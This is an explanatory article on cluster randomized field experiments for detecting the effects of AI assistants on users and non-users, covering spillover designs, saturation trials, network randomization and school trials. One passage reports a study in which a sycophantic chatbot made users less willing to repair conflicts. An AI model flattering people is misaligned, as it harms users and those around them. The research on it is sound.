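# Cluster randomized field experiments on the societal effects of AI assistants

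## What is randomized, and why whole groups

In a cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which groups of people, such as school classes, clinics, firms or villages, get something new and which go without, then compare the two. A field experiment is one that takes place in people's ordinary surroundings rather than in a laboratory. In the experiments covered here, the new thing is an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or a writing, coding or decision aid built on a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it).

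Most trials of AI assistants so far have measured effects on the user, such as whether they work faster or learn more. But an assistant with many users could also affect people who never use it, and some of those effects could be harmful. The more familiar kind of trial, which randomizes individuals, can miss such harm completely. Randomizing whole groups is one way to look for it.

### What a lottery is good for

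Suppose a university wants to know whether an AI tutor raises exam marks. Comparing students who use the tutor with those who don't could mislead, because keen or struggling students may have been quicker to take it up. Assigning access by lottery avoids this problem, because neither trait affects who wins. Ferreira and Tanni (2026) explain in *Why intention-to-treat matters* that randomization balances the groups on both the factors researchers know about and those they don't. If the winners then score higher than the other students by more than chance would account for, the tutor is the natural explanation.

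People do not always stick to the treatment the lottery gave them. Ferreira and Tanni describe a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support, in which 117 of 1,766 patients crossed over to a different treatment from the one they had drawn. Many of them probably switched because they were getting worse, so counting them under the treatment they ended up with would sort patients by how ill they were, which the lottery was meant to prevent. Researchers therefore usually compare the arms (the groups that the lottery made) exactly as drawn, whatever people did afterwards. The difference in outcomes between the arms is the intent-to-treat effect. It measures the effect of offering something, which can be very different from the effect of using it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment in which every member of a group got the same kind of AI help, 28–38% of the people with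 access never used it to make a proposal.

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm get the intervention anyway, which shrinks the measured difference between the arms. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that about 13% of the control group in an online writing task used generative AI. The researchers inferred this from traces such as emojis and pasted fragments of chat, and from sudden jumps in word count among people who had left the page.

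Effects on non-users can be subtler at work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has the AI tool and passes its templates to teammates who don't. The teammates improve, which makes the tool look less effective than it is. This sharing is a problem for a study concerned only with users, but a study of the effects on everyone else needs to measure it.

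### Drawing lots among groups

Researchers often randomize whole groups for practical reasons. Kim, Schauer and Ciolino (2025), in *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research*, give the example of a new teaching method. One teacher can hardly teach half a class one way and half another, so the researcher randomizes classrooms instead. Software can pose the same problem. Hospitals typically launch decision aids for doctors through an update of the whole record system, which reaches everyone at once.

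Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, report that fear of contamination is among the most common justifications for randomizing whole groups. They also accept a rarer justification that matters more here, which is that the researcher may want to measure an intervention's total effect, including its effect on people who did not receive it. Vaccines are the standard example. Vaccinating some residents of a village also protects the others, so a trial that randomized individuals within the village would find a smaller difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated and underestimate the vaccine's total effect.

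Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and usually a neighbourhood, so their results resemble each other. The intracluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters rather than within them. It ranges from 0, where classmates are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where classmates are all identical and a class of thirty carries no more information than one pupil. If it is above 0, a cluster trial needs more people than an individual one.

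Hemming and Taljaard worry more about recruitment than about contamination. If people join a trial after randomization, and they or the recruiters know which arm the group is in, different sorts of people may join each arm. Nobody can predict which way this will bias the result, whereas contamination biases it in a known direction. Hemming and Taljaard advise randomizing individuals wherever that can answer the question. A cluster trial of AI assistants therefore needs a reason to randomize groups, and the best candidate is that one person's access affects other people.

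### From one person's assistant to another person's loss

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user and came to involve other people. It defines a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but is drawn in through information about them, sensors in a shared space, or the assistant's outputs and actions. This definition does not obviously cover someone who is affected by being left out, such as a friend nobody calls any more, and some of the more worrying effects on non-users seem to be of this kind.

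Deskilling, the loss of an ability or the failure to acquire it, could also affect people who don't use AI. A student who asks a chatbot her questions no longer asks the class. Her neighbour, who uses no AI, loses the discussion, the practice of explaining things, and perhaps in time the classmates who could have explained things to him. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities, and heard accounts of the early steps of this process. Thirteen said that AI tools now often stood between them and help from their peers, whether or not they used the tools themselves. One worried that satisfaction with AI answers "creates less discussion". These are students' impressions, and nobody tested their skills, so the idea that the neighbour learns less is still a conjecture.

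Misinformation reaches non-users by a shorter path. Hou and colleagues interviewed a student who had never used generative AI, but when she asked friends for a hint, they gave her code from ChatGPT. If the code had been wrong, the mistake would have come from people she trusted, without the chatbot's warning that it can make errors. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that researchers who put health questions to five popular chatbots in February 2025 judged half the answers problematic. Current models may well do better. But the harm to non-users also depends on how often people pass errors on, and much less is known about that. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI errors can spread through groups without anyone meaning to deceive, and says that the broader patterns remain unclear.

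Dependence on an AI assistant, meaning reliance that is hard to give up or that displaces other people, may also affect the user's friends and relatives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people), and saw more people in person. In 7.7% of the written answers from this group, participants mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. This suggests that a few friends and relatives hear less from someone who has an assistant, though Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the users.

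A chatbot can also affect people who have never used one, by changing how its users handle conflicts with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair it than people who used a less flattering version, by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and 10% when it was live.

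### Small-scale and large-scale interventions

Ordinary trials could miss these effects even if they are real. The clearest example comes from the debate on social media and teenagers' mental health. Critics of the idea that social media did great damage point out that when researchers pay people to quit, their mood improves only a little. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials mostly test what he calls a local, or small-scale, intervention, in which one person quits and nearly everyone around her carries on. The worry is about a global, or large-scale, intervention, in which a whole generation takes up social media.

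He asks us to imagine two trials in the same set of high schools. In one, researchers pick a single student from each school and draw lots on whether that student quits. In the other, they draw lots among schools, and in the chosen schools every student quits. After three weeks they measure low mood in both. The lone quitter still has friends who show her posts, whose own moods may rub off on her, and who may be arranging their social lives online without her. News outlets and other institutions still cater to a public on social media. Felton compares her to the one person who gives up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers. (He adds that he is not claiming social media is as harmful as tobacco, and he takes no position on whether the effects in existing trials count as small.)

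Felton mentions widespread access to generative AI only in passing, as another thing that cluster trials could help to study. His argument probably applies unevenly to AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a chatbot works just as well for its only user, so the penalty for abstaining alone may be smaller. The argument applies more readily to the content that users pass on and to the ways institutions adapt. For example, a teacher who rewrites every assignment on the assumption that students have AI changes the course for those who don't. Felton thinks even a cluster trial would mostly miss such institutional effects, because capturing them would take a change across a large part of a country. His paper also distinguishes joining from quitting, and weeks of exposure from years, and randomizing larger groups doesn't resolve those differences.

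A small effect in a trial that randomizes AI access among unconnected individuals doesn't show that mass adoption would also have a small effect. Suppose a person's exam mark depends on her own access to AI and on everyone else's, and that the two effects add up. The trial finds that her own access lowers her mark by 1 point, and it would find this whatever the effect of everyone else's access. If everyone else's access lowers her mark by another 9 points, mass adoption lowers it by 10. If everyone else's access has no effect, mass adoption lowers her mark by 1, and if it raises her mark by 1, mass adoption leaves it unchanged.

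Some experiments find that effects spread from person to person, and others don't. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe an experiment in which Facebook let American users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. They expect individually randomized trials of social media to mostly underestimate effects, though they grant that feedback between people can also dampen or reverse an effect. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial, directly tested whether patients with a chatbot affected patients without one who had the same physician. It found no such effect, though the researchers note that physicians who talk to each other could have blurred the comparison. Felton's argument therefore removes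 one reason for thinking that mass adoption is harmless, but gives no reason for thinking that it is harmful.

### A school where everybody loses

As an extreme case, suppose the 200 pupils at a school argue about their homework every morning, and these arguments raise each pupil's final exam score by 6 points. A lottery gives 100 of the pupils an AI assistant. Those 100 stop bringing questions, the arguments die out, and all 200 pupils lose the 6 points. If the assistant has no other effect, pupils who would have scored 70 now score 64, whether or not they received it.

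A researcher who compares the two halves of the school finds no difference, because both average 64. The lottery was fair, but the control pupils lost as many points as the others, so their scores no longer show how the school would have done without AI. To see the loss, she needs a school where nobody got the assistant and the average is still 70. She also needs quite a few schools of each kind, because any two schools might differ by 6 points for other reasons.

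Development economists ran into the same problem with the sign reversed. Treating a child for intestinal worms also protects the children around her. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, pointed out that earlier trials had drawn lots among pupils within schools and so had probably understated the benefit. In one of those trials heavy infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% among pupils on a placebo, and a comparison of the two credits the drug only with the gap. (Some of the placebo group's improvement may have been chance, since researchers had picked the pupils for being heavily infected.)

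Miguel and Kremer instead studied 75 Kenyan primary schools that received treatment in three batches of 25. Absenteeism in the treated schools fell by at least a quarter, and untreated children benefited as well. A later reanalysis found errors in the paper. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014) accepted some of the corrections and noted that the reanalysis still found effects on untreated pupils within schools. Assigning whole schools could not separate the effect of a child's own pills from the effect of her classmates' pills. Separating them requires varying how many people in a group get the treatment.

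### What an experimenter can switch on or off

In experiments on AI assistants, the obvious groups to randomize are schools, firms, regions and online communities. In each, it is easier to introduce an assistant than to remove one.

To increase AI use, a school can hand out licences, build an AI tutor into lessons or train its teachers. To reduce it, the school can block AI sites on its own network and devices, or move work back to pen and paper in the classroom. It has little control over students' own phones or what they do at home. Even willing adults are hard to keep off AI. Zhao and colleagues gave participants a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and offered them an $80 bonus for staying off AI for two weeks, but about 19% of those in the two-week group who reached the final survey had still broken the rule.

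Employers have more control over who uses an assistant. A firm can give licences to one site before another, or put an assistant inside software that all staff have to use, as hospitals do with decision aids. It can also withhold licences or block outside chatbots on work machines. Staff can still spread the effects from one site to another. Kim and colleagues note that emergency clinicians may work at more than one hospital and carry what they know between them, and the same is presumably true of consultants and agency staff.

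An experimenter cannot realistically turn off a public chatbot for a whole region. She can instead vary encouragement, for instance by offering free subscriptions or training courses in some towns and not others, or vary the order in which places get a public programme. She could in principle ask a whole community to abstain, but Felton cites a recent cluster trial of quitting social media in which only about 33% of the people around the main participants complied.

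Online communities differ from the other groups because whoever runs the platform can change the environment itself. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) did this on a small scale by switching on AI writing tools in some of a series of ten-minute discussions. On a live forum, moderators could add or remove such tools, or allow AI-written posts in some communities and ban them in others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a field experiment on Reddit that used the site's division into separate topic forums. However, moderators can enforce a ban only to the extent that they can recognise AI text, and members can still write a post with a chatbot in another window and paste it in.

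## Designs that measure spillovers

An experimenter who can switch on an AI assistant for whole groups still has to decide how many people in each group will get it. That decision determines whether she can distinguish harm to users from harm to the people around them.

Suppose she runs a year-long trial in a very large number of school classes. By lottery, some classes get no assistant, some get it for half their pupils, and the rest get it for everyone. At the end of the year all the pupils sit a test without AI. The classes with no assistant average 60 points. In the half-access classes, users average 59 and non-users 57. The full-access classes average 54. (These are invented numbers, and with so many classes chance plays almost no part in them.)

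A researcher who looked only inside the half-access classes would conclude that AI adds 2 points, while one who compared the full-access classes with those that had no assistant would conclude that it subtracts 6. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure different effects.

### From a billion patterns to two numbers

Each pupil in a class of 30 can either get an AI assistant or not, which makes about a billion possible assignments. If a pupil's score could differ under each one, and also depend on what happened in every other class, no trial could estimate much.

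Statisticians simplify the problem with assumptions, the main one being partial interference, which means that spillovers stay inside clusters. If z lists who has access in a pupil's own class and w lists who has it everywhere else, the pupil's score, Y(z, w), can change with z but not with w. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that researchers who accept this assumption don't need to know who influences whom within a cluster, as long as they know who belongs to each cluster.

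Many researchers also assume that only the share of classmates with access matters, not which classmates have it. This leaves 60 possibilities for each pupil, who either has access or doesn't, and has anywhere from 0 to 29 classmates with it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that without an assumption like this, there are so many separate spillover effects that it is hard to estimate any of them without bias. Under this assumption, the average score is Y(a, s), where a is 1 for pupils with access and 0 for those without, and s is the saturation of the class, the share of its pupils who have access. In the example, Y(0, 0) is 60, Y(1, 0.5) is 59, Y(0, 0.5) is 57 and Y(1, 1) is 54.

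The assumption that spillovers depend only on the share of pupils with access, and not on which pupils have it, could fail. A class may lose more if the assistant goes to the one pupil who used to explain algebra to everybody else than if it goes to a pupil who never speaks. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, make a weaker assumption, that the share determines the average score, while who has access can still affect individual pupils. Fang and Forastiere (2025), in *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects*, instead estimate how a spillover varies with the traits of the person it comes from. In a school, that might show whose withdrawal from class discussion harms the others most.

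### Four effects

The usual names for the effects come from Hudgens and Halloran (2008), whose framework vaccine researchers also use. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out that most causal inference assumes spillovers away, although in vaccine trials they are what produces the indirect, total and overall effects. In the example, the four effects are:

| Effect | Who is compared | Half the class has access | Whole class has access |
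|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users with non-users at the same saturation | 59 − 57 = +2 | Unknown, as there are no non-users |
| Indirect | Non-users with pupils in no-AI classes | 57 − 60 = −3 | Unknown, as there are no non-users |
| Total | Users with pupils in no-AI classes | 59 − 60 = −1 | 54 − 60 = −6 |
| Overall | The whole class with no-AI classes | 58 − 60 = −2 | 54 − 60 = −6 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, or 2 − 3 = −1. The overall effect is the average of the total effect, which users experience, and the indirect effect, which non-users experience, weighted by the size of each group. When half the class uses AI, the overall effect is half of −1 plus half of −3, or −2. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls it somewhat awkward that the overall effect has no meaning until someone specifies how people get access.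 AI has no single effect on these classes, because the overall effect is −2 at half saturation and −6 at full saturation.

Which effect matters depends on who is deciding. A parent with a child in a half-access class needs to know the direct effect, and on these numbers should probably ask for the assistant. A head teacher choosing between AI for everyone and AI for no one needs to know the overall effect at full saturation, and should probably choose AI for no one. If users kept their 2-point lead at every saturation, each pupil would do better by taking the assistant whatever the others did, but if they all took it, they would score 54 instead of 60.

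A trial of unconnected students could get the sign wrong for the same reason. In Felton's terms, the large-scale intervention in the example has an effect of −6. If a lone user also gained 2 points, the small-scale intervention would have an effect of +2.

Baird and colleagues describe another pattern, which they call diversionary, in which users gain partly or wholly at the expense of non-users in the same group. Their examples include tutoring for college admissions and grant-writing workshops for a fixed pool of money. An assistant that polishes scholarship applications could have the same effect, with users winning more scholarships, non-users winning fewer, and the total unchanged. Economists designed a French job-placement experiment to test for this kind of effect. The classes in the earlier example don't fit the definition, because even the users end up below 60.

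### None, half or all

Each simpler version of the trial would have measured only some of these effects. A lottery that gave half the pupils in every class access to the assistant would have shown the direct effect of +2, but not the harm to non-users, because there would have been no classes without access to compare against.

Plain cluster assignment gives her the −6, which answers the head teacher's question. But, as in the deworming study, she can't separate the effect of a pupil's own use from the effect of classmates' use, because different combinations of the two can produce the same −6. If a pupil who abstained in a full-access class would still score 60, the whole loss comes from the pupil's own use, and a worried family can protect its child by keeping the child off AI. If the abstainer would score 52, classmates' use lowers the score by 8 points and the pupil's own use raises it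 by 2, so keeping the child off AI makes things worse.

She could also leave out the full-access classes and compare untouched classes with half-access ones. The gap between 60 and 57 then shows the harm to non-users directly, but she doesn't know whether that harm keeps growing as access expands. The class average falls from 60 to 58 at half saturation, so a straight line would put it at 56 at full saturation, 2 points above the true average.

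The full trial, with its three levels of access, is an example of what Baird and colleagues call a randomized saturation design. The experimenter randomly assigns each class a saturation, which is the share of its pupils who get access, and then randomly chooses which pupils get it. Because both steps are random, she can estimate each average score by averaging the scores of pupils with the relevant access status and class saturation. She can also fit a regression with separate terms for users and non-users at each saturation. In the example, the terms for users give total effects of −1 at half saturation and −6 at full saturation, and the term for non-users gives an indirect effect of −3 at half saturation. The other effects can be calculated from these.

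With classes at more levels of saturation, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, she could see whether harm to non-users rises steadily or begins only once most of the class has stopped talking. She could also see how the direct effect, which Baird and colleagues call the value of treatment, changes with saturation. If it rises, abstaining becomes a greater disadvantage as more classmates take up the assistant, which might be one way for dependence to spread through a group. However, for a trial of the same size, varying saturation makes the simple comparison between users and untouched classes less precise.

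Saturation designs also need an accurate count of who has access. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of the sample, so only 20% of the neighbourhood's households were treated. A school would have the same problem if only pupils with a signed consent form could enter the lottery. True saturation can also be higher than intended. If half a class is given access and half of the remaining pupils use a chatbot on their own phones at home, the true saturation is 75%. Uptake may also depend on saturation, since a pupil may be more likely to open the assistant when everyone around her does.

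Classes where no pupil uses AI may be hard to find by now, because many pupils already use chatbots. Baird and colleagues suggest measuring effects from the lowest saturation available. Suppose half of every class used AI before the trial, which had already lowered scores by 2 points, and the experimenter then raises some classes to full access. If those classes score 54 and the others score 58, she measures a loss of 4 points, but her data don't show the earlier 2-point loss.

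### Friends instead of classes

Classes are a crude guide to who affects whom. A pupil may have three close friends in the room, two in another class, and little to do with anyone else. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, address this with an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people into a few situations based on who got the treatment and who knows whom. Researchers then compare people across these situations rather than by their own treatment alone.

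Their main application is an experiment on conflict in American middle schools. The researchers randomly selected 28 of 56 schools to host a programme against bullying and exclusion, then randomly selected half of the eligible students in those schools to attend its meetings. They had asked all the students to name up to ten schoolmates they spent time with, so they could distinguish students who attended from those who only had a friend who attended and those who merely went to a host school. At the end of the year, they asked who had worn the programme's wristband, which almost nobody in the other schools had.

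Attending raised the chance of wearing the wristband by about 30 percentage points. Having a friend who attended raised it by about 15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 to 23. Being at a host school raised it by about 6, but the interval ran from about −7 to 18, so there may have been no effect. Comparing attenders with non-attenders inside the host schools would have badly understated the programme's effect.

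An experiment on an AI assistant could use almost the same design, with the assistant in place of the programme and a test taken without the assistant in place of the wristband. The effect on pupils whose friends have access would reflect lost conversations with those friends and mistakes they pass on. The effect on pupils who have neither access nor a friend with access might reflect a teacher rewriting the homework for everyone.

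Popular students are more likely to have a treated friend, and they also differ from other students in other ways. Aronow and Samii correct for this by giving each student a weight equal to one divided by the probability of ending up in his or her situation. They simulated an experiment 500 times on real friendship networks, with the number of after-school activities as the outcome. The average student took part in about two. The weighted estimates showed no visible bias. A plain comparison of averages overstated the effect of having a treated friend by 0.42 activities, and its 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all 500 simulations.

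The design also needs some people none of whose friends have the assistant. If half the pupils in a large school have it, the chance that a pupil with five friends has none who use it is about 3%. A lower saturation would make such pupils more common, but the experimenter would learn less about mass adoption.

An exposure mapping can be wrong. If a chatbot's mistakes spread through friends of friends, pupils the researcher classified as having "no exposure" may have had quite a lot. Aronow and Samii show that the estimate still has a meaning, but a narrower one. It averages over all the patterns of access the lottery could have produced, so a lottery with a different design could give a different answer.

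### Drawing lots in a network without borders

Online experiments may have no existing groups, such as classes, to randomize. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) sets out to estimate the difference between giving everyone on a social network a new feature and giving it to no one. A company can't observe either situation during a test, when only some users have the feature. It can only approximate them by finding users with enough treated friends to behave as if everyone had the feature, or enough untreated friends to behave as if no one did.

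With a separate coin toss for every user, very few users get the feature along with all their friends. For someone with ten friends, the chance is 1 in 2,048. Ugander and colleagues therefore divide the network into clusters of closely connected people and toss one coin per cluster. If the same person and all her friends fall into two clusters, the chance rises to one in four. The researchers then give more weight to people whose situation was less likely, as Aronow and Samii do.

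Clustering can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate (how much it would vary from one random assignment to the next). Ugander and colleagues prove that with single-person clusters, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of friends people have. They also describe a way of building clusters, by drawing circles of fixed radius around people who are far apart in the network, that makes the variance grow only in proportion to the number of friends. The proof assumes that the number of people within reach doesn't grow too fast with each extra step through the network, which may or may not be true of a given network.

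The researcher has to decide what share of a person's friends must have the feature for that person to count as surrounded by it. Requiring all of them leaves few people to study. Requiring only 70% leaves more, but the estimate is biased if the other 30% affect the outcome. Ugander and colleagues think it may sometimes be worth accepting some bias to get a less variable estimate.

For AI assistants, the method would suit a company that builds a writing aid into a social network or an office messaging system, because the company can see who is connected to whom. It suits a standalone chatbot much less well, because the provider usually doesn't know which of its users are connected. Like plain cluster assignment, the method estimates the difference in outcomes between everyone having access to the assistant and no one having it, but not how much of that difference occurs among people who don't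 use it.

### When spillovers cross the border

Suppose the example's full-access and no-AI classes are in the same schools, and pupils have friends in both. Pupils in the no-AI classes then lose some of their homework discussions too, and score 58 instead of 60. Pupils in the full-access classes regain some discussion through friends in the no-AI classes, and score 55 instead of 54. The measured loss is 3 points, while the true loss from universal access is 6. If access to AI harms neighbours, this leakage between classes will usually make the harm look smaller.

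Baird and colleagues note that researchers can test for spillovers between clusters, and cite the Kenyan deworming study as an example. The basic test is whether untreated clusters near treated ones do better or worse than untreated clusters further away.

The simplest remedy is a buffer zone. The experimenter can leave a gap between the areas with the assistant and the areas without it, or treat a whole area and test only the people well inside it. Both approaches exclude some people from the sample, and those in the middle of a town may differ from those on its edge. Distance also doesn't prevent spillovers that travel through a group chat.

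Making the clusters bigger has a similar effect. An experimenter might divide a region of 36 by 36 kilometres into 81 squares with sides of 4 kilometres. If people are spread evenly and spillovers reach 1 kilometre, 75% of people live within reach of an edge. With 9 squares of 12 kilometres, the share drops to 31%, but the experimenter then has only nine squares to randomize, and one unusual square could swing the result.

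*Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (2023) analyses this trade-off using economist Michael Leung's model, in which spillovers fade with distance but need not stop at a cluster's border. Comparing average outcomes in treated and untreated clusters can then give a large bias because of the people near the borders. Using fewer, larger clusters reduces the bias but increases the variance, and the best number of clusters depends on how quickly the spillovers fade. *Rate-Optimal Cluster-Randomized Designs for Spatial Interference* (2021) also argues for large clusters.

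Faridani and Niehaus (2022), in *Linear estimation of global average treatment effects*, allow spillovers between any two people, as long as the spillovers weaken with distance. They show that a weighted comparison can do as well as any method of its type when clusters are large, but not when they are small. If the effects of different people's access add up, an ordinary regression can recover the effect of treating everyone, even when a lottery assigns access to individuals. In the class example the effects don't add up, because giving access to the first half of the class lowers the average by 2 points and giving it to the second half lowers it by another 4. Applying their methods to a Kenyan cash-transfer experiment raised the estimated effect on consumption by 22%.

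When clusters affect each other, the best choice of saturations (the share of people treated in each cluster) also changes. According to *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022), neither treating everyone or no one in each cluster nor treating the same share of every cluster is necessarily the most accurate design in that case.

All these methods require some idea of how fast spillovers fade with distance, and nobody seems to have a good one for AI assistants. The effects of lost homework discussions probably fade within a few streets, while those of a wrong answer posted on a national forum may not fade with distance. Social distance, which Felton mentions as an alternative to physical distance, seems more promising here but is harder to measure.

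### Staggered rollout

A stepped-wedge trial begins with no cluster having the assistant. At set intervals, a randomly chosen batch of clusters gets it, until they all have it. Schools are often more willing to join this kind of trial because they all eventually get the assistant. That is a drawback when the researcher suspects harm, because every school will be exposed.

Suppose the 6-point loss in full-access classes builds up over three terms, at 2 points per term. Three batches of classes get the assistant at the start of terms 2, 3 and 4, and pupils take an unaided test at the end of each term.

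| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| Batch B | 60 | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Batch C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 |

In term 2, the batch using the assistant is 2 points behind the others. In term 3, the two batches using the assistant are on average 3 points behind batch C. A researcher who averages these comparisons reports a loss of 2.5 points. The full loss of 6 points appears only in term 4, when no class without AI remains for comparison.

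She could instead compare batch A in term 4 with the same classes in term 1, but the difference would include the effects of anything else that changed during the year. If free chatbots at home were also lowering everybody's score by a point a term, batch A would end on 51, and she would attribute the whole 9-point drop to the assistant. A batch that never gets the assistant would solve the problem, but it would break the promise that every class eventually gets it, which made the trial easy to sell. A stepped-wedge trial is most likely to understate slow harms such as deskilling.

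Since each class goes from no access to full access, the trial also has the blind spot of plain cluster assignment.

Fang and Forastiere mention a related design, the switchback experiment, in which everyone has the treatment in some periods and no one does in others. It could work for effects that vanish quickly, such as a change in how many questions pupils ask in class. It would be a poor way to study lost skills, because a pupil who didn't learn algebra in an "on" month still doesn't know it in the "off" month that follows.

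### When the assistant changes during the trial

Ordinary trials rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. The first is that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, and all these designs relax it. The second is that there is only one version of the treatment, which giving an assistant to whole classes doesn't ensure.

Felton points out that "using social media" can mean five minutes a day on one platform or five hours on another, and that the platforms have changed over the years. He thinks trials can still be meaningful, citing a result by VanderWeele and Hernán that the measured effect is an average of the effects of the different versions of the treatment, weighted by how common each version was among the people studied.

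AI companies replace their models often, sometimes without users noticing, and the model changed partway through an education trial in Sierra Leone. Suppose one version of an assistant gives students answers and lowers scores in a full-access class by 9 points, while its successor asks guiding questions and lowers them by 3. If half the classes in a trial use the old version in the autumn and the other half use the new one in the spring, the average loss is 6 points. That average is correct, but it is not the effect of either version, and a school that adopts the assistant now should expect a loss of 3 points.

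When a single class uses the old model, then the new one, and takes one test at the end, researchers may be unable to separate the two models' effects. Habits pupils picked up from the old model could persist when they use the new one.

An update that reaches every class on the same day doesn't bias the comparison between half-access and full-access classes, because both had the same mixture of versions. Updates are a bigger problem in staggered rollouts. If the update arrives at the start of term 3 in the table above, batch A has spent a term with the old model and batches B and C have never used it. A difference between A and B could then come from A's longer exposure or from its use of a worse model. The classes without the assistant may change too, because the free chatbots their pupils use at home are also improving.

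Researchers can guard against model updates during the trial by freezing the model, which some providers allow. But by the time the results are published, they may apply to an assistant that hardly anyone still uses. Researchers can also let the updates through, record which version answered each message, and test pupils in every arm just before and just after each change. With the provider's help, they could randomize which classes get the new model first. This would show whether the update itself helped or harmed pupils, including those who never use the assistant but copy from those who do.

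## Trials in schools and universities

Schools are convenient places for a cluster trial because they already divide pupils into classes, test them regularly and choose the software they use in lessons. By November 2026, the AI Hub for Education, a research group at Stanford University, had counted 52 papers that could separate the effect of AI in schools from other influences, up from 20 in March. Some report randomized trials, and others use methods meant to approximate one. Five of the new studies of AI for pupils took place in American schools, while the March count included none there. The group still describes the evidence as sparse.

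Four trials, in Turkey, Maryland, Tennessee and Sierra Leone, are especially useful here. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an assistant helps the students who have it, but some of their data also bear on students who don't use one. The Stanford update covers schools and adds papers published up to June 2026, so it leaves out the Maryland trial, which took place at a university, and the Tennessee paper, which is dated August.

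### Practising with AI and sitting the exam without it

The Turkish trial is the best-known evidence that an AI assistant can leave its users worse off. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with only a textbook, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gave hints but held back the answers. In practice sessions, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher.

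All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, according to the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), and the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives a similar account of the exam, without the figures. A school that looked only at marks on the practice problems would have been happy to buy either assistant, even though the chatbot left pupils worse at maths than the textbook did.

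Bastani and colleagues appear to have assigned whole classes to the three groups. If so, the 17% loss may have two causes. Students may have learned less because a chatbot did their practice problems for them, and also because their classmates stopped asking questions aloud. Randomizing whole classes alone can't separate the two. Students' own use is the simpler explanation and probably accounts for most of the loss.

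Restrictions on an assistant don't always protect learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for doing well. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than students with only the textbook material. Among students with the tutor, those who had to read on their own before using it did worse than those who had it from the start.

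*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. The most encouraging gains on a later test came where the software combined AI help with practice towards mastery of each skill, but these gains were only marginally significant.

An exam can show that students failed to learn something, but finding out whether pupils lose skills over years of using AI takes much longer, and the evidence on that so far comes from outside randomized trials. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked at ordinary studying and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spend on maths problems and what they learn from them. (Four of the five authors work for the textbook publisher McGraw Hill.) The Decoder, a news site, describes a study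 of 26,000 students in which the harm to learning took two years to appear. It also reports an analysis of more than 500,000 grades at Berkeley, in which the share of top marks in courses heavy on writing or programming has risen by 13 percentage points since the launch of ChatGPT. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gain.

Studies like these, which don't use a lottery, can't rule out that other changes over the same years, such as more lenient marking, explain the results. But the Berkeley pattern resembles the Turkish one, with better marks when students have AI at hand and no improvement when they don't. If the harm takes two years to surface, a one-term trial will miss it.

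### Lower marks in classes that hardly used the tutor

The University of Maryland was considering giving a study assistant to all 40,000 of its students. The provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). After a pilot in a few dozen classes, the university looked for instructors to take part in autumn 2025 (University of Maryland, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*).

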